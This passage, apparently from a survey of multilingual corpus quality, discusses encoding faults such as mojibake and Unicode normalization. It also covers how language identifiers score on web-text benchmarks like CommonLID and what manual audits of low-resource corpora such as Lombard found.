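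Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) report in *GlotCC* that when OCR software misreads Arabic as Latin script, the output is full of the letters *i*, *j* and *l*. They encountered such text while building a web corpus in more than 1,000 languages.

Badly encoded PDFs made up most of the corpus that Caswell and colleagues crawled for Varhadi, a relative of Marathi spoken in central India. Their printed sample includes the words "îëàí Éàãóá". Decoded in the same way as the stove line, these become "олан Йагуб", which appears to be Azerbaijani in Cyrillic letters (*olan Yaqub*, roughly "Yaqub, who is"). If so, the text was both badly encoded and mislabelled as a language spoken thousands of kilometres away.

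Kudugunta and colleagues report a similar case in MADLAD-400. The corpus labelled Dotyali, a language of Nepal, consisted mainly of misread PDFs. It had 1,765 documents, about twice as many as the Wolof corpus, with 871. The developers relabelled it as noise and kept it as an example. Some of this text probably reached Common Crawl through websites that extract text from PDFs and publish it as ordinary pages.

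### Letters that look the same but do not match

Even correct Unicode text can be damaged on its way into a corpus. In many South and Southeast Asian scripts, a consonant letter includes a vowel, usually *a*, unless a sign called the virama suppresses it. The Hindi word क्या (*kyā*, "what") consists of *k*, the virama, *y* and a long *a*. If spaces appear around the virama, the word splits into *k*, an isolated virama and या (*yā*), the Hindi word for "or".

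Kudugunta and colleagues found that the virama was "often messed up" in their Common Crawl text, for reasons they did not identify. They ran a correction on 40 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Burmese and Khmer. According to their notes, the correction removes unnecessary spaces between the virama and the next character. But the published line of code only matches a virama with a space on both sides. If the developers ran the code exactly as printed, words with a single stray space beside the virama would have stayed broken.

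Other text is inconsistent from the start. Unicode can represent *á* as a single code or as *a* followed by a separate accent. The two look identical, and the Unicode standard treats them as equivalent, but a program that compares codes directly treats them as different. A word with $n$ such letters has $2^n$ possible encodings, so "Yorùbá" can be encoded in four ways. Normalization converts them all to the same form. The usual choice, NFC, uses the single code where one exists.

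Túbòsún, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus*, found this problem in 25,001 lines of Yorùbá that editors had corrected by hand in 2022. They found that 15,451 lines (62%) were not in NFC, and many sentences used both forms. Such inconsistency inflates vocabulary counts and prevents exact matches. The word-list filters that developers use to clean small corpora could therefore treat a Yorùbá word as unknown if the list contains only its other form.

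Normalization fixed most of these lines but not every inconsistency. In 35 sentences, the mark under a letter was a short vertical line instead of a dot. The two look the same to most readers but are different marks in Unicode, so the researchers had to correct these sentences separately. Yorùbá also has letters such as *ọ́* for which Unicode has no single code. About 91% of the sentences contain at least one of them, and a program that assumes one code per letter will miscount the letters or separate them from their marks.

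The 62% is weak evidence about Yorùbá on the web, because the corpus comes from careful editors, while most web writers leave the marks out because they lack suitable keyboards. The editors had checked every word, so the faults that remained show that people cannot find them by reading.

Look-alike letters from different alphabets cause similar trouble. In *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) ran a short sentence with an emoji and look-alike letters through three text-analysis programs. A person would count 8 words and symbols, but the programs counted 9, 13 and 13.

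In some languages the look-alikes are more common than the correct letters. Chechen uses a letter called the palochka, which resembles a capital I and is missing from many keyboards. Bapna and colleagues found the correct code in only 3.8% of their crawled Chechen data, compared with 33.6% for the Latin capital I and 30.4% for the digit 1. The Chechen sentences that Caswell and colleagues had collected from speakers to train their identifier also used the digit 1. They warn that the identifier may therefore handle text with the correct letter poorly, which would disadvantage people who spell Chechen correctly.

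Bapna and colleagues also tested how such substitutions affect translation into English by swapping letters in their test sentences and measuring chrF, a metric similar to chrF++.

| Languages | Correct letters | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Adyghe, Avar and Chechen | 49.6 | 49.3 to 49.4 |
| Chuvash | 42.3 | 43.0 |
| Akan, Bambara, Dyula and Ewe | 33.6 | 25.3 to 25.8 |

The Chuvash model did slightly better with the wrong letters, which were several times more common in the crawl. For the four West African languages, replacing ɛ and ɔ with look-alikes or with the "3" and ")" that people use in text messages lowered performance by about eight points. The likely explanation is that a model performs well on spellings that are common in its training data, correct or not.

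### Why garbled text fills small corpora

The problem in the Varhadi crawl also appears in other languages. Caswell and colleagues found that misrendered non-Unicode text made up most of their corpora for Turkmen and Aymara, a language of the Andes. Their Aymara sample includes "ukagupixog", a meaningless string that begins with *uka*, the Aymara word for "that".

Garbled text is often regular. When a program reads Windows-1251 text as Windows-1252, every Russian *о* becomes *î* and every *а* becomes *à*. The result has letter patterns as stable as those of Russian, so statistically it resembles a separate language. A language identifier may assign most of it to the nearest language on its list, as it may with text in any unlisted language. This would explain why Caswell and colleagues found different kinds of noise concentrated in different corpora. The stove line may have been labelled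 Lombard because it contains *ü*, *ì*, *ò* and *à*, which all occur in Lombard.

The design of fastText also allows it to give a confident label to text that resembles nothing in its training data. To save memory, it uses a formula to assign each character sequence to one of a fixed number of slots, two million by default, instead of keeping a separate entry for every sequence. Kargaran and colleagues point out that a sequence absent from the training data therefore shares a slot, and a vector, with sequences from real languages.

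According to Kargaran and colleagues, these collisions tend to favour languages with a lot of training text or a large set of characters. Large languages therefore receive garbled text too, but it does far more damage to small ones. Suppose an identifier labels 200,000 garbled pages as Russian and 20,000 as Varhadi. MADLAD-400 has about 400 million Russian documents, so the garbled pages would make up about 0.05% of a corpus that size. If the crawl contained 1,000 genuine Varhadi pages, 95% of the Varhadi corpus would be garbled.

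### Removing the garbage or recovering the text

Kargaran and colleagues created GlotLID's noise labels. They trained version 3 of the identifier on six kinds of noise:

| Kind of noise | Where the training examples came from |
|---|---|
| Misread Arabic PDFs | Google searches for combinations of *i*, *j* and *l* |
| Letters separated by spaces | Generated from ordinary text |
| Images and other files opened as text | Generated from such files |
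| Text misread in a Latin encoding | Google searches for strings such as "áàãà" |
| Text misread in an Arabic encoding | Google searches for typical characters |
| Text full of replacement characters | Generated by inserting them at random |

The identifier groups these into three labels. Kargaran and colleagues also discard text if at least 10% of it is in a script that does not fit its label.

Kudugunta and colleagues used a simpler rule for MADLAD-400. It flags sentences that contain three replacement characters in a row or show other signs of poor quality, and removes a document if more than 20% of its sentences are flagged. The calculation did not work for languages written without spaces between words, so the supposedly clean Burmese, Khmer, Thai, Lao and Tibetan corpora are identical to the uncleaned ones.

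These methods reduce the amount of misidentified text in a corpus, but they don't reduce the loss of usable text. Labeling the stove page as noise would remove it from the Lombard corpus but not return it to the Russian one. That loss hardly matters for Russian, but the filter could also discard genuine Limbum. Limbum text in its old font is full of accented letters too, so an identifier trained on strings like "áàãà" might well label it as noise.

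Recovering the text is harder because a developer needs to know the language and the font to choose the right conversion, but the identifier cannot recognize the language until the text has been converted. Myanmar Tools avoids this problem for Burmese because the script narrows down the language. For fonts that reuse Latin letters, developers could train an identifier on examples in the old encoding and convert whatever it finds. They would need a separate conversion table for each font, like the ones Bapna and colleagues tried to reconstruct.

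### Has UTF-8 solved the problem?

Di Cristofaro cites a W3Techs figure from July 2024 that 98.3% of websites use UTF-8, and the share has since reached 99.0%. This is good evidence that fewer new pages will suffer the mistake that garbled the stove line, but it doesn't establish that encoding faults are disappearing.

Old pages stay online, and many corpora combine crawls spanning more than a decade. MADLAD-400 uses every Common Crawl release up to August 2022, which includes the years when Zawgyi was dominant. Kargaran and colleagues cite a 2010 page from the Saudi newspaper *Al-Jazirah* as an example of garbled Arabic. According to Common Crawl's figures, the UTF-8 share is also lower among pages than among websites.

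UTF-8 only determines which bytes represent which character codes, so text can be valid UTF-8 and still contain the wrong codes. Zawgyi text, Limbum in its old font, a Chechen word with the digit 1 and badly extracted PDF text can all be valid UTF-8, as can "Ïå÷ü" once someone has copied it into a modern page. A website that contains nothing else would still count towards the 99%.

None of these studies measures how much text a corpus loses to encoding faults. The figures for Yorùbá and Chechen describe inconsistency in text that survived, and the Limbum figure comes mostly from one book. Researchers could measure the loss by sampling pages before language filtering, repairing the faults they can, and running the same filters on the original and repaired versions. The difference would be a minimum for each language, since it would miss text in fonts that nobody has decoded.

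## How language identifiers score on labelled web text

To count an identifier's errors on web pages, researchers need pages whose language a person has checked. Most public test sets contain clean text instead. FLORES+, one of the most widely used, has about 2,000 public sentences that professionals translated into more than 200 language varieties. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues released CommonLID in January 2026 to test identifiers on web text. It contains 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties. More than 80 volunteers labelled the lines in languages they speak.

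### How the volunteers built the test

Random sampling would rarely find pages in a language such as Breton, so programs chose the pages for the volunteers. FastText, OpenLID and GlotLID each selected up to 1,000 documents per language from each of two Common Crawl releases, and the researchers added documents from MADLAD-400. A volunteer chose a language, read documents that a program had labelled as that language, and highlighted the parts that were in it.

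This method leaves out any text that all the programs missed, so nobody can calculate true recall from CommonLID. Suppose 1,000 pages exist in a language and the programs together find 600. If GlotLID recognises 540 of those 600, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall is 54%. The gap is probably widest for the smallest languages. Some volunteers ran out of documents because the programs had found so few.

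CommonLID also lacks much of the web's junk, because it keeps only lines that a person recognised as a language. Labelling mojibake as Lombard therefore doesn't lower an identifier's score, so precision measured on CommonLID is likely to be too high as well.

Many of the highlighted passages included stray English lines, and the researchers used another identifier, langid.py, to remove them. It mistook so many lines of Scottish Gaelic, Irish, Nigerian Pidgin, Southern Sotho and Shona for English that they had to exempt all five languages. In the remaining languages it probably removed some genuine lines, most likely those that look most like English, which would make the test slightly easier.

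Of the lines collected, 67,625 had labels from at least two volunteers, who disagreed on 3.2% of them. More than half the disagreements were between two kinds of Arabic. A few labels are probably wrong. One of the published examples of GlotLID's errors is a line about religious freedom that a volunteer labelled Uzbek and GlotLID labelled Uyghur. The line uses the Uyghur name for China, "Xitay", rather than the Uzbek "Xitoy", so GlotLID was probably right.

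### All languages or only the covered ones

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested eight identifiers. CLD2 is an older Google program, and FUN-LangID, also from Google researchers, looks for common substrings. Franc compares three-letter sequences, and AfroLID is a neural network for 517 African languages. The fastText model is the 218-language version from the NLLB translation project, not the 176-language one. All scores are macro-averaged F1, in percent.

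| | CommonLID languages covered | FLORES+, covered languages | CommonLID, covered languages | CommonLID, all 109 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96 | 96.5 | 68.6 | 60.4 |
| CLD2 | 68 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 49.5 |
| fastText (NLLB) | 74 | 92.2 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 76 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 47.4 |
| FUN-LangID | 86 | 86.2 | 57.8 | 46.4 |
| Franc | 70 | 80.4 | 61.3 | 39.3 |
| CLD3 | 55 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 34.3 |
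| AfroLID | 23 | 67.9 | 43.5 | 9.2 |

An identifier scores zero on a language it has no label for, so the last column follows from the others. If an identifier covers $n$ of the 109 languages,

$$F_{\text{all}} = F_{\text{covered}} \times \frac{n}{109}$$

For CLD2, this gives 79.3 × 68/109, or 49.5. The covered score measures how well an identifier handles the languages on its list. The score over all 109 is more useful to a developer who wants text in as many languages as possible, because it includes the languages that the identifier would lose completely.

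CLD2 has a higher average than GlotLID on covered languages, but the two averages include different languages, and GlotLID's 96 may include harder ones. For a fairer comparison, the researchers combined CommonLID with five other test sets and kept only 76 languages that seven of the identifiers share. GlotLID scored 91.6 and CLD2 84.7, although most of the six sets are cleaner than CommonLID. CLD2 is about 14 times as fast as GlotLID, processing roughly 44,000 lines per second on a laptop processor. GlotLID's false positive rate averaged 0.006% over the 1,351 languages it shares with FUN-LangID. At that rate, if one page in 100,000 is in a given language, only about 13% of the pages in that language's corpus would actually be in the language.

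An identifier's score on the languages it covers also depends on the languages it doesn't cover, because it labels text in those too. AfroLID labels every English, Indonesian or Uzbek line as some African language, which sharply lowers its precision. When Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2026), in *AfroScope*, tested it only on CommonLID lines in 25 African languages, its F1 was 90.5 instead of 43.5. Differences in sampling may explain a little of this gap, but most of it must come from removing the other languages. A developer who runs AfroLID on a whole crawl should expect an F1 closer to 43.5.

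### How much of the drop comes from web text

GlotLID scores 96.5 on FLORES+ but 68.6 on CommonLID. Some of its errors are typical of web text, where names, abbreviations and stray words from other languages give an identifier little evidence of the main language. It labelled "Tags: Champions League, Liverpool F.C., Real Madrid C.F." as Banjar, a language of Indonesian Borneo, and a French line advertising a Calvin Klein magazine as Northern Sotho.

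Very small samples also contribute to the drop, alongside the difficulty of web text. CommonLID's languages range from Uzbek, with 43,189 lines, to Polish, Irish, Acehnese and Ancient Greek, with one line each, and all count equally in the average. If an identifier labels the single Polish line correctly but also labels ten other lines Polish, its precision for Polish is 1 in 11 and its F1 is 17%. In three of the other test sets, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues excluded every language with fewer than 300 lines because very small samples gave unrepresentative results. GlotLID scored 85.8 on one of these sets, which consists of social media posts full of emoji, hashtags and non-standard spelling.

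CommonLID also has overlapping labels. It contains 16,306 lines labelled Arabic and 26,152 labelled Standard Arabic, and it has separate labels for Chinese and Mandarin. An identifier can lose points by giving the more specific label where the volunteer gave the broader one.

Accuracy, the share of lines labelled correctly, is less sensitive to these tiny classes. Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) report in *MixLID* that GlotLID correctly labelled 99.4% of FLORES+ sentences across 110 combinations of language and script, and 94.6% of CommonLID lines across 58, so its error rate was about nine times as high on web text. The drop in accuracy is probably a better guide to the effect of web text than the 28-point fall in F1, but it mainly reflects languages with thousands of lines.

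Newer identifiers have improved on this only slightly. Hong and colleagues' own model, MixLID, reached an F1 of 85.8 on the 58 combinations, against 83.5 for GlotLID. In April 2026, the mobile operators' association GSMA and the company Pleias released CommonLingua, which covers 334 languages (GSMA, 2026). According to tech.africa's *Pleias, GSMA release CommonLingua for 61 African languages*, it reached an F1 of 79 on CommonLID, more than ten points ahead of the leading alternatives. Hong and colleagues' comparison doesn't support such a lead. CommonLingua trailed MixLID by eight points on the labels those two models share, while GlotLID trailed MixLID by two on the labels it shares with MixLID. The reported lead may depend on which languages were included in the average. CommonLID now has a public leaderboard that shows results for each language separately, according to Burchell's *CommonLID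 Update* (2026), so developers can check the languages they need.

### Testing on scripture

GlotLID scored 93.0 on Bible translations in 927 languages, and FUN-LangID scored 89.1 in 837. These scores are much higher than those on CommonLID. For most rare languages, however, the Bible is the main or only text that GlotLID's developers had for training. An identifier trained this way can learn the names and phrases of scripture along with the language. Both can raise its score on Bible translations, and the test may include verses from its training data.

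Franc also scored much higher on text that resembled its training data, which is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. On a test made from translations of the Declaration, it scored 95.9 across 407 languages, higher than every other identifier. On CommonLID it scored 61.3. Macro-averaging inflates scores further because it weights all languages equally, and most languages in a thousand-language test are rare ones, whose training and test data are the most alike.

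Kwon and colleagues found that religious text, mostly from the Bible, makes up 73% of the sentences in the African part of GlotLID's training data and 95% of those in AfroLID's. They also checked the tests for overlap with the training data. For 7% of CommonLID's African lines, a single sentence in GlotLID's training data contained every four-word sequence in the line, so even this web test slightly overstates GlotLID's performance.

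In *ConLID*, Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues (2025) estimated how a change of subject matter affects an identifier's score. They trained a fastText-style identifier on GlotLID's data for 2,099 languages. It scored 98.6 on held-out text from the same sources and 89.3 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For the 95 languages with only Bible text in training, it scored 78.2. It still scored well on some of these languages, so training only on the Bible can't be the sole cause of the errors.

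Their remedy, ConLID, also trains the identifier to give similar vectors to texts in the same language and dissimilar vectors to texts in different languages. This raised the score on the Declaration by 3.2 points for 30 languages with fewer than 10,000 training sentences, but by only 0.7 points for the other 330.

Foroutan and colleagues ran ConLID on documents that GlotLID had labelled for FineWeb2. The two models' labels matched on about 91% of documents in languages with more training data, but on only 59% in 273 low-resource languages. Foroutan and colleagues think GlotLID is usually wrong when the labels differ, given ConLID's gains on the Declaration. That is plausible, but nobody had checked the documents. Hong and colleagues found ConLID five points behind GlotLID on CommonLID, though mostly on larger languages. GlotLID's training on scripture may also affect which web pages it accepts,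 since it tends to favour religious text.

### Close relatives, dialects and other scripts

Czech and Slovak share whole sentences, such as "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"). For *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) collected such sentences for four pairs of closely related languages. They searched for sentences made up entirely of words that are among the 10,000 most frequent in both languages. Speakers or advanced students then judged whether each sentence was correct in their language.

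An unbiased identifier would split these sentences about equally between the two languages in a pair. For three pairs, the table shows the percentage that each identifier assigned to the less common language.

| | Slovak (with Czech) | Catalan (with Spanish) | Galician (with Portuguese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 62 | 15 | 15 |
| OpenLID | 9 | 1 | 31 |
| GlotLID | 17 | 12 | 2 |
| CLD3 | 21 | 34 | 47 |

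Every identifier favoured the more common language, except that fastText preferred Slovak to Czech. Each label is correct for its sentence, but a Slovak page made up of such sentences would usually end up in the Czech corpus. The sentences average only six to eight words, and longer pages normally contain words that occur in just one of the two languages, so the bias mainly affects comments, captions and other short texts.

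Text in one small language can also be mislabelled as another. On the Declaration, ConLID mistook Chimborazo Highland Quichua, a language of Ecuador, for 15 other languages, and 60% of those errors were labelled as Southern Pastaza Quechua, another Quechuan language. Most languages with poor scores were confused with only a few others, and 99.6% of ConLID's errors on the Declaration were between languages written in the same script. A developer could therefore train a second classifier just to separate the likely candidates. Kwon and colleagues did this for frequently confused African languages and improved F1 on them by 1.6 points.

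High averages can hide these confusions. *OpenLID-v3* reports that, on its set of Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter accounts, GlotLID recognised only 24% of the 94 Serbian accounts and the new OpenLID recognised 31%. The new OpenLID found 76% of the Bosnian accounts, but only 37% of the accounts it labelled Bosnian were Bosnian.

Arabic dialects are harder still. The new version of OpenLID uses a single Arabic label for eight of them because the previous version kept confusing them. This avoids many errors, but the labels can't be used to measure how much of a corpus's Arabic is Egyptian or Moroccan. CommonLID is a weak test here too, because it has about 1,600 lines in five Arabic dialects, compared with more than 42,000 labelled Arabic or Standard Arabic. Progress on other dialects suggests that identification of Arabic dialects could improve. Meister and colleagues raised F1 from 53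 to 72 on a test of closely related varieties by splitting words into pieces differently for each language.

Identifiers can also mistake text for languages that aren't closely related to its own. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports a test on 200 texts in five languages, 40 of them in Somali. FastText's 176-language identifier recognised only three of the 40. GlotLID missed 11 and gave them labels such as Wolof, Kinyarwanda and Bambara, none of which is close to Somali. With so few texts, the plausible range for GlotLID's F1 of 83 is 71 to 92. But the result suggests that an identifier can lose a large share of Somali text while adding mislabelled text to several smaller corpora.

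Tests that cover more African languages give lower scores. Kwon and colleagues found that GlotLID scored 94.3 on the 25 African languages in CommonLID, 74.0 on 117 in the Declaration, and 71.9 on a test with 640. Part of the decline is because GlotLID has no label for some of the added languages. The languages with enough web text to enter CommonLID, which do not include Wolof, are probably also easier to identify than average.

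Most identifiers fail when a language is written in an unexpected script. When Tichý and Libovický converted Russian, Bulgarian and Macedonian text to Latin letters, fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID all scored zero, while CLD3 scored 76 for Russian and 68 for Bulgarian. All four scored zero on Kazakh in Arabic script. Removing accents did much less damage, and most identifiers still scored above 80 on Czech, Slovak and Vietnamese. A program made all these changes, so the scores don't measure how often people write this way.

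### Text in two languages

Many people mix languages within a post or a sentence. CommonLID's volunteers marked the dominant language of a mixed line. If no language dominated, the researchers kept a copy of the line under each label, so an identifier that gives one answer gets at least one copy wrong.

Some programs are designed to identify every language in a text. MaskLID runs an identifier such as GlotLID once, hides the words that support the first answer, and runs it again. Radoła and colleagues found that this produced exactly the right set of languages for 16% of texts that mixed Wolof and French, 10% for Hindi and English, and only 3% for Nepali and English. Their method raised these figures to between 34% and 38%. MaskLID scored 61% on Turkish and German, so the difficulty depends heavily on the languages involved.

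MixLID labels each word separately. In Hong and colleagues' test on 11 language pairs, it labelled 93% of words correctly, compared with 55% for CLD3. Its training data included text from the same collection as the test, which probably helped. It still led on a second test, with 94.5%, nine points above the next-best program. Neither test includes an African language, and every pair contains English or German. Even with word labels, developers who store each document under one language must decide whether a post in Wolof and French belongs in the Wolof corpus, the French corpus or neither.

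### Language models as identifiers

Large language models can also identify the language of a text when prompted. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues compared four OpenAI models with GlotLID on about 15,000 lines from their six test sets. The OpenAI models received instructions but no examples. The table shows the F1 scores.

| | 1,351 languages | African languages | 76 common languages |
|---|---|---|---|
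| GlotLID | 90.0 | 90.6 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.3 | 66.6 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 57.3 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 60.4 | 55.1 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.5 | 43.6 | 81.0 |

GPT-5 nearly matched GlotLID on the common languages but trailed it by 20 points across 1,351 languages and by 24 on African languages. Part of this gap may come from the tests, because the test text for most of the 1,351 languages is largely scripture, which GlotLID's developers also used to train it. GPT-5's training data probably includes many Bible translations too, but its developers didn't train it specifically to tell them apart.

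Language models have improved quickly at this task. Meister and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT had an F1 close to zero on more than half of 670 languages. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (November 2026) tested whether models can work out a language's grammar from examples. In that study, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly named 80% of 195 languages, and two models with public weights, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, named 66% and 59%. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-5's, because these models saw 16 sentences with translations instead of one line, and the sentences didn't come from a web crawl.

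Such models need too much compute to be the first filter for a whole crawl, but they could check the pages that a fast identifier has assigned to a rare language. Checking MADLAD-400's 871 Wolof documents would take very little compute. This could remove much of the text wrongly labelled as Wolof, but it wouldn't recover Wolof pages that the fast identifier had labelled as something else.

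## Manual audits of how much text is in the labelled language

A test set measures an identifier's errors on lines chosen for the test, so somebody has to read part of a finished corpus to find out what it contains. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022) did this for 205 corpora in *Quality at a Glance*, using a method that later audits have copied. They drew 100 random lines from each corpus, or all of them if there were fewer, and a volunteer gave each line one of six labels.

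| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A natural sentence or long fragment in the right language | "The Constitution of South Africa" |
| Short | Right language, but only a word or brief phrase | "movies, dad" |
| Boilerplate | Right language, but formulaic or machine-made | "Reference number: 13634" |
| Wrong translation | Both languages are right, but the two sentences don't match (translation corpora only) | A Dutch line about Mark Rutte paired with an English one about Boris Johnson |
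| Wrong language | Real text in some other language | Irish in a Zaza corpus |
| Not language | Codes, symbols, garbled characters or a bare name | "TSA PM704" in a Tswana corpus |

The first three labels together count as usable. The 51 volunteers were proficient in about 70 languages. When none of them spoke a language, a volunteer searched the web for the line, which often led to the original page and a clue to its language, such as a language code in the address. A corpus with nothing in the right language took a few minutes to judge, and a well-formed one in an unfamiliar language took up to two hours.

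### How far to trust 100 lines

If a share $p$ of a corpus is usable and the reader judges $n$ random lines, the result will fall within about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the true share 95% of the time. With 100 lines and a true share of 50%, that is 10 percentage points either way. The formula works badly near zero, but if none of the 100 lines is usable, the true share is probably below 3%. The size of the corpus hardly matters, so 100 lines tell as much about 100 million sentences as about 10,000. They easily separate a good corpus from a ruined one, but they can't separate 85% from 90%.

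Readers also make mistakes, which a larger sample doesn't remove. Kreutzer and colleagues had people who did not know a language repeat the work of people who did. On six OSCAR corpora, the two groups agreed about whether a line was usable 98% of the time. On ten corpora of translations, they agreed 79% of the time, ranging from 96% for Bambara, a language of Mali, to 64% for Turkish. Agreement was probably higher for Bambara because most of that corpus was obvious junk, whereas the Turkish one required readers to judge whether a fluent sentence matched its English partner. Non-speakers can therefore identify very bad corpora but are much less reliable on those of middling quality. The instructions also asked readers to be forgiving, so the published shares are closer to an upper limit than to an average estimate.

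### What 205 corpora contained

The corpora came from five datasets. OSCAR and mC4 contain monolingual text. The other three contain sentences paired with translations, usually in English. CCAligned takes its pairs from Common Crawl, ParaCrawl from selected websites, and WikiMatrix from Wikipedia.

| | Corpora read | Usable, languages counted equally | Usable, weighted by size | Under half usable | None usable |
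|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 | 7 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 | 0 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 | 1 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 | 7 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 205 | | | 87 | 15 |

CCAligned's Wolof corpus is one of the 15 corpora with no usable text. It nominally contains 88,441 sentence pairs. Of the sampled pairs, 95% were not language and 18% were pornographic.

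The audit found 87 corpora that were under half usable, but the proportion among all the published corpora is probably lower, because Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately read at least the ten smallest in each dataset. Of the 87, 67 are translation corpora, where a pair fails if the sentences don't match, even when both are in the right language. In WikiMatrix, 68% of pairs failed for that reason and only about 8% contained a wrong language or no language, so a developer who wanted only the text in each language could use most of it. OSCAR and mC4 are a better guide for pretraining, and 20 of their 99 corpora were under half usable.

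The two averages in the table explain why few people had noticed the problem. A random sentence from mC4 has a 63% chance of being in one of its eight largest languages, which are all nearly clean. Developers had also tested these datasets mainly in large languages. OSCAR's developers, for example, had trained models in Bulgarian, Catalan, Danish, Finnish and Indonesian.

### Small corpora and bad corpora

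Smaller corpora usually had a smaller usable share. The rank correlation between size and usable share was 0.66 in mC4, 0.53 in CCAligned, 0.49 in WikiMatrix, 0.43 in ParaCrawl and 0.37 in OSCAR. A correlation of 1 would mean that the larger corpus always had the larger usable share.

Small size was a warning sign of a bad corpus in OSCAR but a less reliable one in mC4, so developers still have to inspect the text. All 11 of OSCAR's bad corpora had 104 lines or fewer, and every OSCAR corpus in the audit with more than 200 lines was at least 81% usable. In mC4, some large corpora were bad too. Of the 7.8 million sentences in its Marathi corpus, 40% were usable, as were 17% of the 2.7 million in its Luxembourgish corpus. Its Yorùbá corpus had only 46,000 sentences, but 85% were usable.

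Many of the mislabelled pages in mC4 were in languages that its identifier, CLD3, did not cover. Much of the Shona corpus was in Kinyarwanda, a distant relative of Shona, and much of the Hawaiian corpus was in Twi, a Ghanaian language unrelated to Hawaiian.

Corpora for languages written in a script other than their usual one were among the worst. Many people type Hindi, Urdu or Arabic in Latin letters. CCAligned lists 3.8 million pairs for Hindi in Latin script and 5.6 million for Arabic, but only 1% of the sampled Hindi pairs and none of the sampled Arabic pairs were usable. The mC4 corpus for Japanese in Latin letters contained Spanish, French, English and Portuguese.

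Filtering the corpora afterwards also removed much of the good text. Kreutzer and colleagues trained a transformer language identifier and used it to filter CCAligned corpora that were less than half correct. Median precision rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall fell by 77.5%. The filter worked unusually well for Lingala, a language of the two Congos, raising precision from 8% to 80%, but it still threw out half of the good sentences.

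### When the label itself is wrong

Some corpora have the wrong label even though no language identifier misclassified the text. Datasets label languages with short standard codes, such as *sn* for Shona, and Kreutzer and colleagues found 83 codes that were invented, outdated or wrong. Seventy of these were in a sixth dataset, JW300, which its developers took from the Jehovah's Witnesses website.

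JW300 lists 48 sign languages among its 417 languages, but none of those 48 corpora contains transcribed signing. The one for Zambian Sign Language is in English, and most of the others are in English or Spanish. The site probably labelled these pages as sign language because they carried videos with sign-language interpretation. Another 12 codes begin with *jw*, which was once the code for Javanese but is used here as a prefix for varieties without their own code, such as Valencian.

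One such error affects more than one dataset. The code *als* officially means Tosk Albanian, but Wikipedia uses it for Alemannic, the group of German dialects that includes Swiss German. FastText's developers trained their identifier on Wikipedia and kept the code, and OSCAR's developers used fastText. OSCAR's *als* corpus is 93% good text if it is treated as Alemannic.

Another 59 codes are ambiguous because one code also covers the language of another. WikiMatrix, for example, has separate corpora for Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian and a fourth for Serbo-Croatian, and nothing in the dataset explains how the fourth differs from the others.

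### "Representation washing"

Kreutzer and colleagues use the term "representation washing" for what happens when a dataset's long list of languages creates a sense of growing equity that its contents don't support. They describe two ways this could do harm. If researchers test a model on a bad corpus, it may score well and make it seem that models already handle the language. If they train a model on the corpus, it may do badly, and they may conclude that the language is unusually hard. In both cases, people who might have collected better text could turn to something else.

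The audit didn't test this argument about how researchers and funders behave, but it did provide some evidence that bad corpora go with bad models. For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared their results with the performance of a translation model trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar data. Translation quality into English had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the usable share of the corpus, 0.66 with its size, and 0.73 with the product of the two, which estimates the number of good sentences. With only 21 languages, the differences between these correlations are uncertain, but their order makes sense because a model learns from the good sentences.

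### Lombard in newer datasets

The datasets in that audit date from 2021 or earlier, and developers have since adopted better identifiers and filters. Signoroni and Rychlý repeated the audit for Lombard in June 2026, with 100 examples from each corpus. Unlike Kreutzer and colleagues, they counted boilerplate separately. The NLLB corpus is a set of translation pairs from the project of the same name, while the other three contain ordinary text.

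| | Examples in the corpus | Usable | Boilerplate | Wrong | 95% range for usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (with English) | 8,725,803 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 0.2–5% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1,608,399 | 12% | 1% | 87% | 7–20% |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | 93% | 0% | 3–14% |
| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45% | 23% | 32% | 36–55% |

The ranges (calculated here from the sample size) show that chance alone can't explain the poor results for the first three. But they leave the actual amount of text very uncertain. NLLB could contain from about 15,000 to 475,000 usable pairs.

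The errors differ across the four corpora. In HPLT 3.0, the identifier had mostly confused Lombard with neighbouring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. Glot500 contained car advertisements in Romanian. The 99% figure for NLLB includes wrong translations as well as text in other languages, so some of that text may be Lombard.

None of the text in CulturaX's Lombard portion is in another language, but nearly all of it consists of bot-written Wikipedia stubs about towns and railway stations. Signoroni and Rychlý counted the first example of each template as correct and the repeats as boilerplate. Kreutzer and colleagues count boilerplate as usable, which would raise CulturaX's score from 7% to 100% and Glot500's from 45% to 68%. The 100% figure is a fair measure of language identification, but 7% better reflects how much of the text could teach a model how Lombard speakers write.

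A native speaker of the variety of Brescia, in eastern Lombardy, judged all the samples. This reader doesn't seem to have rejected western text too readily, having accepted 99% to 100% of OLDI Seed, a professionally curated corpus with no text in eastern spelling. The comparison with the older audit is less reassuring, because Kreutzer and colleagues found 13% of WikiMatrix's English–Lombard pairs usable, while the new figure by the same rule is 31%. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of it may come from different readers or different editions of the dataset, since the newer audit drew on 10,435 pairs and the older one on 43,790.

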